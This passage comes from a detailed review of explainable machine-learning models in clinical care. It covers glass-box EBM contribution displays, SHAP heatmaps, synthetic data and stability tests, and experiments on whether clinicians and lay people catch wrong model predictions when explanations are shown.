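The conversation led to eight fewer false alarms but one more missed disorder. The four women whose disorders were missed all had mild conditions. Carlin, Seear and colleagues (2020), in *Risk and resilience*, reviewed the midwives' notes on the same women and found family support recorded for 94% of those without a diagnosis and 61% of those with one. The number of women is small, but the findings support talking about strengths as well as symptoms. They don't show whether a model would improve the conversation.

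### Twenty answers and a distress questionnaire

The model's outcome is the K5, a questionnaire that asks how often in the last four weeks a person has had each of five feelings, such as being nervous or without hope. Each answer scores 1 to 5, so the total runs from 5 to 25. Wang and colleagues count 12 or more as high distress, so a single point can change a woman's label. About 35% of the women met this cut-off. Brinckley, Calabria and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability, validity, and clinical utility of a culturally modified Kessler scale (MK-K5)*, point out that the cut-off comes from population surveys and, as far as they know, isn't based on evidence about later mental health.

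The assessment produced 345 variables per woman. The team ranked them by importance using a random forest, reviewed the top 31 with health practitioners, and kept 20. These include self-blame, loneliness, sleep, smoking, housing, gambling in the family and a partner's behaviour.

Because 288 women is a small sample for training a model, the team added synthetic records. Its preferred method, TVAE, is a neural network that compresses each real record into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the record from them. It then generates synthetic records from random numbers. The team trained the chosen EBM on equal numbers of real and synthetic records and tested it only on real ones.

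### Green and purple bars

The prototype display uses horizontal bars to show how one woman's answers contributed to her estimated risk. The bars are labelled with her answers and accompanied by images from the assessment. They are green for answers that lowered the estimate and purple for answers that raised it.

The published example is a woman the model rated low-risk. She hardly ever blames herself or feels lonely, manages well from day to day, sleeps well and almost always makes her family proud. These five answers have green bars, but her need for help with housing has a purple one. The purple bar gives a midwife a reason to ask about housing, which she might not do if she saw only "low risk".

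But the assessment already records that this woman needs housing help and produces a summary for planning her care. The bar adds only how much her answer changed the estimate, which is a poor guide to how much housing matters to her. A woman about to lose her home needs help even if her answer contributes little to the estimate.

The colours can also offend. Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues' earlier study of the same pilot, *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights* (2025), shows an EBM's explanation for a woman who said she "often" makes her family proud. That answer raised her estimated risk, and only "almost always" was strongly protective. Because contributions are centred, the second-best answer can look like a risk if most women choose the top one. Having three children in her care also raised her estimate. A midwife would have to explain such a bar carefully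 to a woman who fears losing her children.

Skipped questions need similar care. The 2025 study coded them as −1, so a model can learn a contribution for not answering, as the Tübingen model did for missing blood tests. A woman may skip a question about a controlling partner because she has no partner or because she is afraid to answer.

### Asking the mother

Wang and colleagues propose the following workflow if later studies support using the model:

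1. The mother completes the usual assessment.
2. The display shows the answers that most raised or lowered her estimated risk.
3. The midwife discusses them with her, asks whether the explanation reflects her experience, and invites her to choose her own priorities and supports.
4. The midwife combines this discussion with clinical judgement, safety procedures, local referral options and the mother's preferences.
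5. The service records what it did and monitors whether the tool improves engagement, trust and timely care.

In the third step, the mother can correct errors that no medical record would reveal. She may say that she chose the wrong image, or that her sleep is poor because of a noisy neighbour. She may agree that she is lonely but care more about her housing. She can't check whether the model gave loneliness that weight, or whether loneliness predicts distress in other women. Her agreement therefore confirms only that the explanation fits her life, and a poor model could also produce an explanation that does.

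The workflow doesn't specify what happens to the estimate when the mother disagrees. If she chose the wrong image, the midwife should correct the answer and run the model again. If the answer is right but she rejects its importance, the model's output stays the same and the midwife has to decide how much weight to give the estimate. Wang and colleagues say services would need a process for women and communities to challenge harmful interpretations.

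A woman who wants to challenge the model also needs information that the bars don't show. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* describes a proposal to let patients demand an explanation of how the system uses their data, how it might be biased, how well it performs and how much it influenced the decision.

Midwives may also not look at the bars when they agree with the rating. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician expected to open an explanation only if the model's rating differed from their own. A midwife who did the same, and who agreed that the woman in the example was low-risk, would never see the purple bar for housing. The display should therefore show the bars by default.

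### Does the ranking survive synthetic data?

Wang and colleagues ran two tests of stability. The first compares the importance rankings of EBMs trained with and without synthetic data, using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If each of n features moves by d places between the rankings, the correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For TVAE, the correlations ranged from 0.734 to 0.822, depending on how many synthetic records the team added. With 20 features, this means that a feature typically moved about four places in the ranking at the lowest correlation and three and a half at the highest. For CTGAN, another method, the correlation was 0.890 at one setting and 0.448 at another.

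The TVAE results suggest that synthetic data roughly preserved the original ranking, but they don't show that the ranking was right. Synthetic patients added to the pneumonia records, for example, would probably show the same asthma effect, and a high correlation would only confirm that the synthetic data had reproduced the mistake.

A more demanding test would retrain the model on different samples of real women. The most important feature was loneliness in this pilot's 2025 study and self-blame in its 2026 study. Such swaps are common when features overlap. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, found that correlated features can trade places in a SHAP ranking when only the random seed or another training setting changes, with almost no effect on accuracy. In their tests of XGBoost, averaging over many independently trained models made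 the rankings much more stable. The averaging inside an EBM should also help, though its models are not independent.

A rank correlation also counts a swap at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top, where a midwife will look. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) instead measures how far down a ranking the order is reliable, by repeating a post-hoc explanation 50 times and checking how much the scores of different features overlap. The same idea would work for repeatedly retrained EBMs. In the 2026 pregnancy model, family pride, day-to-day management and sleep had average importances of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.32, so their order may well be due to chance.

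### Do small changes alter the explanation?

The second test concerns individual women. The team took 30 cases, randomly changed each answer with a probability of 5% to 8%, and compared the contributions before and after. It repeated this ten times. The measure was cosine similarity, which multiplies the old and new contribution of each term, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

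Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the contributions keep the same proportions and 0 if the two lists are unrelated. The chosen model scored 0.968, the highest value in the study.

Much of this follows from the test's design. At these probabilities, only one or two of the 20 answers change on average, and in 19% to 36% of cases none do. In an EBM, only terms that contain a changed answer can change. The invented contributions below show how much the result depends on which answer changes.

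| Answer | Original | Housing answer changed | Self-blame answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-blame | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Loneliness | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Family pride | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Day-to-day management | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sleep | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Housing | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Similarity to original | 1 | 0.95 | −0.09 |

The housing bar changes colour, but the similarity is still 0.95. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) likewise reports that a common distance measure can make explanations look stable even when the top-ranked features change.

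A woman's explanation should change if she answers that she almost always blames herself instead of hardly ever, so the drop to −0.09 is not a fault in the model. A program that showed every woman the same bars regardless of her answers would score a perfect 1 but be useless. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat an explanation's sensitivity to changes in the input and its fidelity to the model as separate measures. A stable explanation also does not mean that the model is right about the woman.

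The study also gives no similarity score for the EBM without synthetic data, so readers can't tell whether adding the data made individual explanations more stable.

### How much did the synthetic data help?

| | Real data only | With TVAE data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.836 (±0.032) | 0.867 (±0.015) |
| F1 score, which combines precision and recall | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| AUROC | 0.933 | 0.934 |

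These are averages over three random splits into training and test data. The accuracies are consistent with test sets of about 59 women, so the gain is about two more correct ratings per test set. Judging by the accuracies and F1 scores, the new model found about three more women with high distress and raised one more false alarm. But the AUROC hardly changed, so the new model ranked the women no better than before. Lowering the original model's threshold for "high risk" might have had the same effect without synthetic data.

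The team also tried 24 combinations of method and amount of synthetic data and preferred the one with the best test results, which favours combinations that scored well by chance. Accuracy was higher than the original with all eight amounts of TVAE data, so the gain doesn't depend on one lucky setting, but all eight used the same three splits. In the 2025 study, an EBM trained on the same pilot without synthetic data had an accuracy of 0.849 in ten-fold testing, and the new result lies inside its 95% interval of 0.817 to 0.881.

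The reported performance of both versions is probably too high, because the team selected the predictors before splitting the data. The random forest that ranked the 345 variables used outcomes from women who were later in the test data. If 300 of those variables were pure noise, about 15 would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Practitioners may have removed some of these chance associations, but the team should repeat the selection within each training set.

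Some predictors also closely resemble the outcome:

| Predictor | Similar K5 item |
| --- | --- |
| Recently feeling that life is not worth living | Without hope |
| Feeling worried | Nervous |
| Struggling from day to day | Everything was an effort |

An AUROC of 0.93 is less impressive because the model predicts some answers about distress from others. A midwife who wants to know a woman's K5 score can ask the five questions. The model also gives her another single rating, which she could rely on as some midwives relied on the old score. The case for using it therefore depends on whether the bars lead to better conversations.

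Nobody has yet tested the contributions as prompts for a conversation. Eight women told Ratajczak and colleagues about good experiences with the assessment, but these women were motivated volunteers and did not use the model. Wang and colleagues did not test the display with mothers or midwives, and they had no data from outside the pilot. The records did not identify the six sites, so they couldn't train the model on five and test it on the sixth. They say the model is not ready for clinical use and call for Aboriginal-led design work and testing in real care first.

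## Intubation risk: clinicians compare heatmaps with other displays

No one has yet tested the pregnancy model's bars with midwives, but in intensive care, researchers have asked clinicians to compare several displays of feature contributions. These displays explain black-box models, and most of them use SHAP values, so the findings apply only indirectly to EBMs.

Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the comparisons discussed here, with 206 clinicians. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement.org, summarises their study. The model estimates whether a patient will soon need intubation, in which doctors place a tube in the windpipe so a machine can support breathing.

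### Six hours of measurements on one screen

The data came from 4,608 adults in the MIMIC-III database. Clinicians chose ten variables, including heart rate, breathing rate and the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient inhales (FiO2). The model uses hourly values from six hours to predict intubation in the next hour. The study reports seven hours of data per patient, so the seventh is probably the hour of the outcome.

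The researchers included one intubated patient for every two others. Intubation within any given hour is much rarer in a real unit, so the model's probabilities would be too high there. The model trained on the Erbil heart attack records has the same problem.

The team trained seven types of model, including an EBM. A random forest had the highest AUROC, 0.94, slightly ahead of the neural networks, so the team built its displays from the random forest's SHAP values.

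The most influential feature was FiO2 in the current hour. Staff raise this setting when a patient's breathing worries them, so the model's predictions partly reflect their concern. A doctor who sees a large contribution for FiO2 may be looking at the effect of a decision staff made an hour earlier, which is weaker confirmation of risk than a new sign of illness.

The clinicians compared three displays of one patient's prediction:

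- **Temporal force plot.** An ordinary force plot lays the contributions end to end along a line, so that those raising the risk push against those lowering it. The study's version adds the patient's recent history.
- **Temporal bar chart.** Bars show how important the measurements were over time.
- **Dual-encoded heatmap.** A grid shows two things together: the raw measurement, such as a breathing rate of 32, and its signed SHAP value.

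The heatmap therefore puts raw values beside feature contributions, as the grid of patients A, B and C did. With the other two displays, clinicians had to combine the two in their heads.

*Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality* (2021) used a similar grid to show SHAP values by variable and time for individual intensive care patients, with red for raised risk and blue for lowered risk. For one patient with an 86% predicted risk of death, the grid marked rises in bilirubin and white blood cells 40 hours before death and a faster heart rate 4 hours before death.

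### Liked best and misread most

Xian and colleagues recruited the clinicians through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. The clinicians answered seven multiple-choice questions that tested whether they could read the displays. They also rated usefulness, ease of use and their intention to use each display.

| Display | Comprehension answers correct | Clinicians who preferred it |
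| --- | --- | --- |
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Heatmap | 76% | 55% |

The clinicians clearly preferred the heatmap and rated it the most useful and the easiest to use, but they gave wrong answers about it three times as often as about the force plot. Reported ease of use is therefore a poor guide to whether people are reading a display correctly. Similarly, the most confident group of doctors in the first Münster study misjudged almost one statement in five.

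The comprehension gap may exaggerate the heatmap's weakness. Questions about a grid with more information tend to be harder, and the clinicians saw it only briefly. The overall average was 78%, below the unweighted mean of the three scores (86%), so the questions were probably not spread evenly over the displays. A fairer test would use identical questions about the same patient on every display, and repeat them after some practice.

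The clinicians' preference for the heatmap over the other displays is better established than how much they liked it, because the article does not give the length of the rating scale. The heatmap's average ratings for usefulness, ease of use and intention to use were all close to 3.8. That would be close to "agree" on a five-point scale, but just below neutral on the seven-point scale used in the original questionnaire, which the team adapted.

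### One patient over time

A time-by-feature grid covers a single patient, and the contributions in all its cells add up to one score, whereas each row in the grid of patients A, B and C added up to a different patient's score. The numbers below are invented. Each cell shows a measurement, with its contribution in brackets.

| Measurement | Two hours ago | One hour ago | Now | Row total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
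| FiO2 (%) | 40 (+0.1) | 50 (+0.2) | 60 (+0.9) | +1.2 |
| Breathing rate | 22 (+0.1) | 26 (+0.2) | 32 (+0.7) | +1.0 |
| Heart rate | 96 (0.0) | 104 (+0.1) | 112 (+0.3) | +0.4 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 93 (−0.1) | 95 (−0.1) | 97 (−0.2) | −0.4 |
| Oxygen pressure in blood (mmHg) | 88 (−0.1) | 88, carried forward (−0.2) | 88, carried forward (−0.2) | −0.5 |

With an intercept of −1.6, the score is +0.1, which is a risk of 52.5%.

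To fill such a grid, an EBM needs a separate feature for each measurement at each hour. With xₖₜ as the value of measurement k at hour t, the score is

s = β₀ + Σₖ Σₜ fₖₜ(xₖₜ)

and each cell is one value of one curve. The ten variables and six hours of the intubation study would give 60 features and 60 curves. At the Münster team's pace of three minutes per curve, physicians would need three hours to inspect them.

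Because each hour has its own curve, an oxygen pressure of 88 can contribute differently at different hours. Neighbouring hours also carry overlapping information, like the haemoglobin columns in the Tübingen model, so the row total is more dependable than the colour of any single cell.

Trends are harder to represent. In a model without interaction terms, a breathing rate of 32 now has the same contribution whether the rate an hour ago was 16 or 32. If risk depends in a simple way on how much the rate has risen, two curves can represent this, with a higher current rate raising the score and a higher earlier rate lowering it. The heatmap then confusingly shows a reassuring blue cell for an earlier hour when the patient was already breathing fast. For more complicated trends, developers can add a feature for the change or a pair term for the two hours, chosen from 1,770 possible pairs. Neither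 belongs to a single hour, so both must be shown outside the grid.

A hospital could produce a grid with the same layout by running a simpler EBM every hour. That model would need only the ten current measurements as features, and each column would add up to that hour's prediction. A dark cell at two o'clock would then show how a measurement affected the two o'clock estimate, whereas in the intubation study's grid it would show how the two o'clock value affects the current estimate. Clinicians cannot tell the two grids apart by looking, so the display needs a label.

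The oxygen pressure row could also mislead a doctor, because its three hourly values come from one blood sample. The software copied the first value into the next two hours. The intubation study filled gaps this way or with the population average. Unless the copied cells were marked, they would look like two more laboratory results.

### Contributions, counterfactuals and rules

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) studied whether 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems valued feature contributions more than other kinds of explanation. The model being explained was a neural network that uses 55 features, measured over time, to predict whether a hospital patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

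The participants worked through five synthetic cases, which the researchers had made by slightly altering the records of high-risk patients. For each case, they read a table of the patient's data and ranked the five features that they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw three explanations in random order and could revise the ranking after each:

- An attribution gives a signed contribution for each measurement at each time. The display drew the measurement as a line and the contributions as red bars along it, so it also combined raw values with contributions.
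- A counterfactual shows changes that would bring the patient below the high-risk threshold, such as a slower heart rate and a higher blood pressure.
- A rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction high, such as a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92, almost regardless of the other measurements.

The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method. It moves step by step from a typical patient's values to the current patient's values and adds up how much each measurement changes the output along the way. The researchers then rescaled the results by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The rescaled contributions no longer add up to the prediction, and their signs can change. For example, if the average contribution is +0.02, a measurement that contributes +0.01 becomes negative even though it raised the predicted risk.

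The participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral. These are the averages during the five cases:

| | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
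| Features re-ranked, out of five | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, but by small margins. Average trust in all three types of explanation was between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". When the participants judged each type again at the end, attributions still had the highest averages for trust and understanding, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. The difference was clearer in the written comments, where 15 of 24 comments on attributions were positive, compared with 4 of 23 on counterfactuals and 5 of 25 on rules.

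The re-ranking is the only result in the table that does not rely on self-report. After seeing the attributions, a typical participant changed the position of fewer than one in five features. A clinician can move closer to the model's view whether or not the model is right, so Brown and colleagues go too far in taking such changes as a sign that explanations can improve decisions. Every case also involved a patient whom an expert considered high-risk, so the study could not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

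When asked how long attributions should be, 30 of the 39 participants wanted only the few most important features with their values. However, each explanation in the study showed only five to seven features, so the participants rejected a full list without having tried one.

### What cardiologists asked for

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) compared the same three kinds of explanation in interviews with 15 German professionals: twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. All of them saw one patient's predicted risk of a sudden worsening of heart failure. A random forest made the prediction from seven laboratory measurements, but it was trained on too little data for clinical use. The attributions were SHAP values drawn as bars.

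Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP bars first, and ten ranked the rule last. The rule used only two of the seven measurements, and ten participants found it too simple to help much. One cardiologist objected that "the patient is reduced to two lab values."

More worryingly, six participants read the counterfactual table's three separate what-if scenarios as measurements over time. A cardiologist also warned that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give an unnecessary transfusion. A large SHAP bar for haemoglobin could prompt the same mistake.

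Participants wanted the bars to include each measurement's normal range and show how the measurement had changed. For one participant, a steep rise mattered more than a single value. The dual-encoded heatmap shows these changes and could easily include a column for the normal range. But several participants also needed help with the axis, including one who admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was.

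Clinicians may have been enthusiastic partly because they agreed with the model. Ten participants remarked that the SHAP explanation matched their clinical experience, mainly because it gave most weight to NT-proBNP, a standard blood marker of heart failure. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians likewise found that explanations helped their trust most when the key features agreed with what they knew. A reviewer looking for errors can learn more from a surprising explanation, and ratings based on one plausible example cannot show how clinicians would react to a surprising one.

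Clinicians may also distrust bars because they look too simple. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians about SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a glass-box model made of weighted rules. They concluded that the simplicity people often praise in importance scores may also make the scores hard to believe.

### Five bars or sixty cells

Clinicians in the two 2026 studies of explanation types may have wanted similar amounts of detail, although their requests seem to conflict. Brown and colleagues' participants wanted less detail about a model with 55 features and asked for only the top few. Haas and colleagues' participants wanted more than the two measurements the rule gave them, but were mostly content with a chart for a model that has only seven features.

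A good reason to use a short list is that clinicians can read it quickly. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, clinicians said that visual explanations can be confusing and slow to read in a busy clinic, especially when they have to judge how several features combined. That study used LIME, another post-hoc method, but clinicians reading a grid of 60 cells would have to make the same kind of judgment.

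In the invented grid, the three largest contributions are the current FiO2, breathing rate and heart rate. A short list of only these would show three measurements raising the risk and nothing lowering it. It would leave out the six small contributions from oxygen saturation and oxygen pressure, which together subtract 0.9.

A reviewer needs to see those six cells because they may be wrong. The oxygen pressure of 88 comes from a sample taken two hours ago, when the patient needed much less oxygen. If a new sample changed that row from −0.5 to +0.5, the risk would rise from 52.5% to 75%. The saturation of 97% is also less reassuring than it looks in blue, because the patient now needs 60% oxygen to reach it. A model without interaction terms gives the same contribution to a 97% saturation in someone breathing ordinary air. A doctor could spot both problems in the full grid, but would have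 no reason to look for them after reading the short list.

Developers can keep most of the short list's speed by ranking row totals instead of cells. The top three then become FiO2 (+1.2), breathing rate (+1.0) and oxygen pressure (−0.5), so the old blood sample appears on the screen. Developers can also reserve places in the list for the largest contributions in each direction. The full grid should still be one click away.

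Clinicians seem to favour this kind of layering. Eight of Haas and colleagues' participants wanted to combine explanations, and one suggested showing the SHAP bars by default with more detail on request. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of clinical text, clinical experts rated heatmaps and bar plots of SHAP values for single words below every new format that the researchers tried. They gave the highest ratings to plots that grouped the contributions by symptom and came with a written summary. Findings about text may not carry over to blood tests, but this one suggests that ten rows with totals may work better as a first view than 60 hourly cells.

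None of these studies measured how often a short list omits a contribution that would have changed a clinician's mind. The clinicians' preference for brevity is evidence of what they will read on a busy shift, but it doesn't show that the omitted contributions are unimportant, because clinicians can't judge the importance of contributions they were never shown.

### From SHAP values to EBM contributions

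No published study appears to have tested heatmaps of EBM contributions with clinicians. Researchers have tested other explanations on users, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 such studies from a search in May 2024. SHAP is common in this kind of research. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) classes clinicians' reactions to SHAP as positive in some studies and neutral in others, based mostly on interviews, surveys and think-aloud sessions.

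Two studies are more relevant to EBMs. The twelve Münster doctors read EBM curves and coloured pair tables, which show how a model treats all patients, whereas a contribution heatmap explains one patient's prediction. *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways* presents PatWay-Net, another readable model, which uses measurements over time to predict admission to intensive care. Its dashboard summarises the most influential measurements, then plots selected ones. The medical experts found it helpful, and all preferred simple plots.

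The evidence on layout should carry over fairly well. For an EBM without interaction terms, SHAP values can equal the model's own contributions, and Integrated Gradients would give a similar result. On a smooth additive model's log-odds score, it assigns feature i the amount

fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the typical patient's value. This is the ordinary contribution, measured from a different starting point. A clinician reading signed, coloured numbers therefore faces much the same task whichever method produced them. The wishes for raw values, normal ranges and trends are likely to apply to EBMs too.

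The units are a bigger obstacle, because SHAP software usually explains a random forest in percentage points of risk, while an EBM adds log-odds. Some participants in Haas and colleagues' study already struggled with the axis of a SHAP chart, and a contribution of +0.4 log-odds is harder to grasp than a rise of 8 percentage points. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* proposes displays for a children's intensive care unit and also expects their users to have limited knowledge of how to interpret risk information from models.

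Interaction terms add to the difficulty. SHAP divides their effects among the features, so the clinicians in the intubation study never saw a separate cell for a pair. With 60 features, InterpretML's current default would add 180 pair tables, three times the number of cells in the grid. The 76% comprehension was measured on a heatmap without pair cells, so it is weak evidence of how well clinicians would read one with them.

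Of the study's results, the trust ratings apply least to EBMs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) stresses that EBMs give exact explanations of individual predictions, but clinicians cannot see this advantage on the screen. A heatmap that misrepresents its model can look as convincing as an accurate one. The ratings therefore do not show whether clinicians would trust an EBM's contributions more, or whether more trust would be justified.

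Xian and colleagues are well placed to fill part of this gap because they have already trained an EBM on the same patients. They could redraw the heatmap with the EBM's contributions and ask a new group of clinicians the same seven questions, once with the pair terms in separate cells and once with a model that has no pair terms.

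## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions

Clinicians can like a display and read it correctly without noticing that the prediction it explains is wrong. Few studies both include wrong predictions and compare decisions made with and without the explanation, and none of those that tested clinicians used an EBM.

### A readable price model and an apartment with three bathrooms

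*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. A linear model is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines, so it resembles an EBM in form.

The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, and they saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well, such as $350,000 per bathroom. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

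People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people followed those of the eight-feature black box. They would have done better to follow them more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

At the end, participants saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which tested whether they would catch the model's error. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms alone raised its estimate by $700,000. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the prediction. On a similar apartment with two bathrooms, people who had no model made better estimates than people who had one. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave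 much the same results.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. People in the first two experiments had also just guessed the model's output, and those who could see the weights guessed well, so they had a high number in mind when they gave their own estimate. Two further experiments changed these conditions:

- In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. When they then revised their estimates, seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistakes.
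- In the fourth, 800 people skipped the guessing step, and half of them saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the weights again made people correct less. With it, everyone corrected more, and there was no longer a significant difference between the groups.

The third experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that judging first solved the problem. In the fourth, the warning included the odd combination and appeared only when the model was badly wrong, whereas a hospital's warning system would also raise false alarms.

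Doctors know far more about potassium than most people know about New York property, so they may notice an odd case more easily. But a grid of EBM contributions contains many more numbers than a list of two weights and could distract a busy reviewer in the same way.

### Data scientists looking at EBM curves

In the one experiment with EBM software, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020) gave eleven data scientists a model of American incomes and asked them about its behaviour. Six used curves from InterpretML and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model.

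The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made predicted income spike at 38. The notch in the intensive care curve for the P/F ratio arose in a similar way. Although the researchers asked directly about age and income, only four of the eleven participants expressed doubt. One participant with the InterpretML curves saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

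Only three participants noticed that two columns held the same information about education, and one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 data scientists followed. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features seemed the most important. Participants given InterpretML plots read them more accurately than those given SHAP plots, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. But the wrong names did not significantly change how many people voiced suspicions or how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral.

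These results concern how well people inspect curves before deployment, since nobody had to check a prediction against a person's record. The comparison with SHAP needs some caution, because the two tools explained different models and several of the researchers had helped build InterpretML. Physicians inspecting a clinical model would know the subject better than these participants, though the Münster team also noticed its own members inventing explanations for odd curves.

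### Clinicians who received wrong advice

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 5 cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation, which was wrong in 4 of them. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the errors. Five specialists scored each drug as a good (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice for each patient.

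Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. With advice, the score depended on the explanation:

| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo ("based on diagnosis codes") | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a list of features. This score was significantly lower than the score without advice, but not significantly lower than the score for wrong advice with no explanation. The experiment therefore shows that a feature list did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, and gives only weak evidence that the list made the advice more harmful.

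Clinicians also ignored much of the good advice. They scored 0.356 across all 12 cases with a recommendation, but would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation. A display that made them more suspicious of every recommendation would help them catch more errors, but they would also ignore more good advice.

The feature list resembled the short lists of contributions in many clinical displays, so the result is a reason for caution about EBMs too. However, the researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model, as they might in a hospital that used the same EBM for years.

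Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. The clinicians saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap over the chest X-ray, marking the areas that influenced the model's prediction.

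Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmap recovered about 2.3 points of the loss (95% interval −2.7 to +7.2). This is not clear evidence of a benefit, but the interval is wide enough that explanations could undo more than half of the harm.

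The study is only weak evidence about EBMs, because an X-ray heatmap is very different from a contribution heatmap. For the model biased by age, the X-ray heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, and clinicians had to work out that weak bones stood in for old age. An EBM would show a large contribution labelled "age 84", which is much easier to notice. But the doctor would still have to decide that the contribution was too large, even though old age does make pneumonia more dangerous.

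### Later studies

More recent experiments with tabular patient data rarely measure how often reviewers catch errors separately from how often they agree with the model. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* had ten clinicians review predictions, shown with explanations, of whether patients needed hospital admission. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. The paper concludes that they relied on the model too much, even when it was wrong. The average alone can't establish this, because a reviewer who is always right would also agree 86% of the time with a model that is right 86% of the time.

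*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* describes a 2025 experiment in which 63 clinicians saw predictions of how much blood a chest surgery patient would need. Adding SHAP plots and a clinical explanation made them more willing to accept the predictions, but greater acceptance is good only when the predictions are right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that accuracy improved, but all the advice in that study was correct, so it could not test whether explanations help people catch wrong advice.

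The same survey describes an older surgical risk tool, built partly from additive models, that is the clinical tool most similar to an EBM in this literature. Physicians judged eight to ten cases each, and the tool listed the three features that contributed most to each prediction. Their sorting of patients by risk improved by a net 12% for kidney injury and 16% for admission to intensive care. However, the physicians saw the risk estimate and the features together, so the estimate alone may have produced the gain.

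*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study that measured the effect of explanations separately from the effect of predictions. In it, 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not significant.

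Some evidence suggests that explanations do help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people reading radiology reports. When both the reader and the AI were wrong at first, seeing the explanation moved readers towards the right answer. The survey also describes a study in which radiologists learned fewer false lessons from a poor model when it came with explanations. This may be because people reading a report or an image can see when the explanation doesn't fit it. A doctor reviewing EBM contributions can check the patient's value in this way, but not the amount the model added for it.

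### How many studies measured decisions

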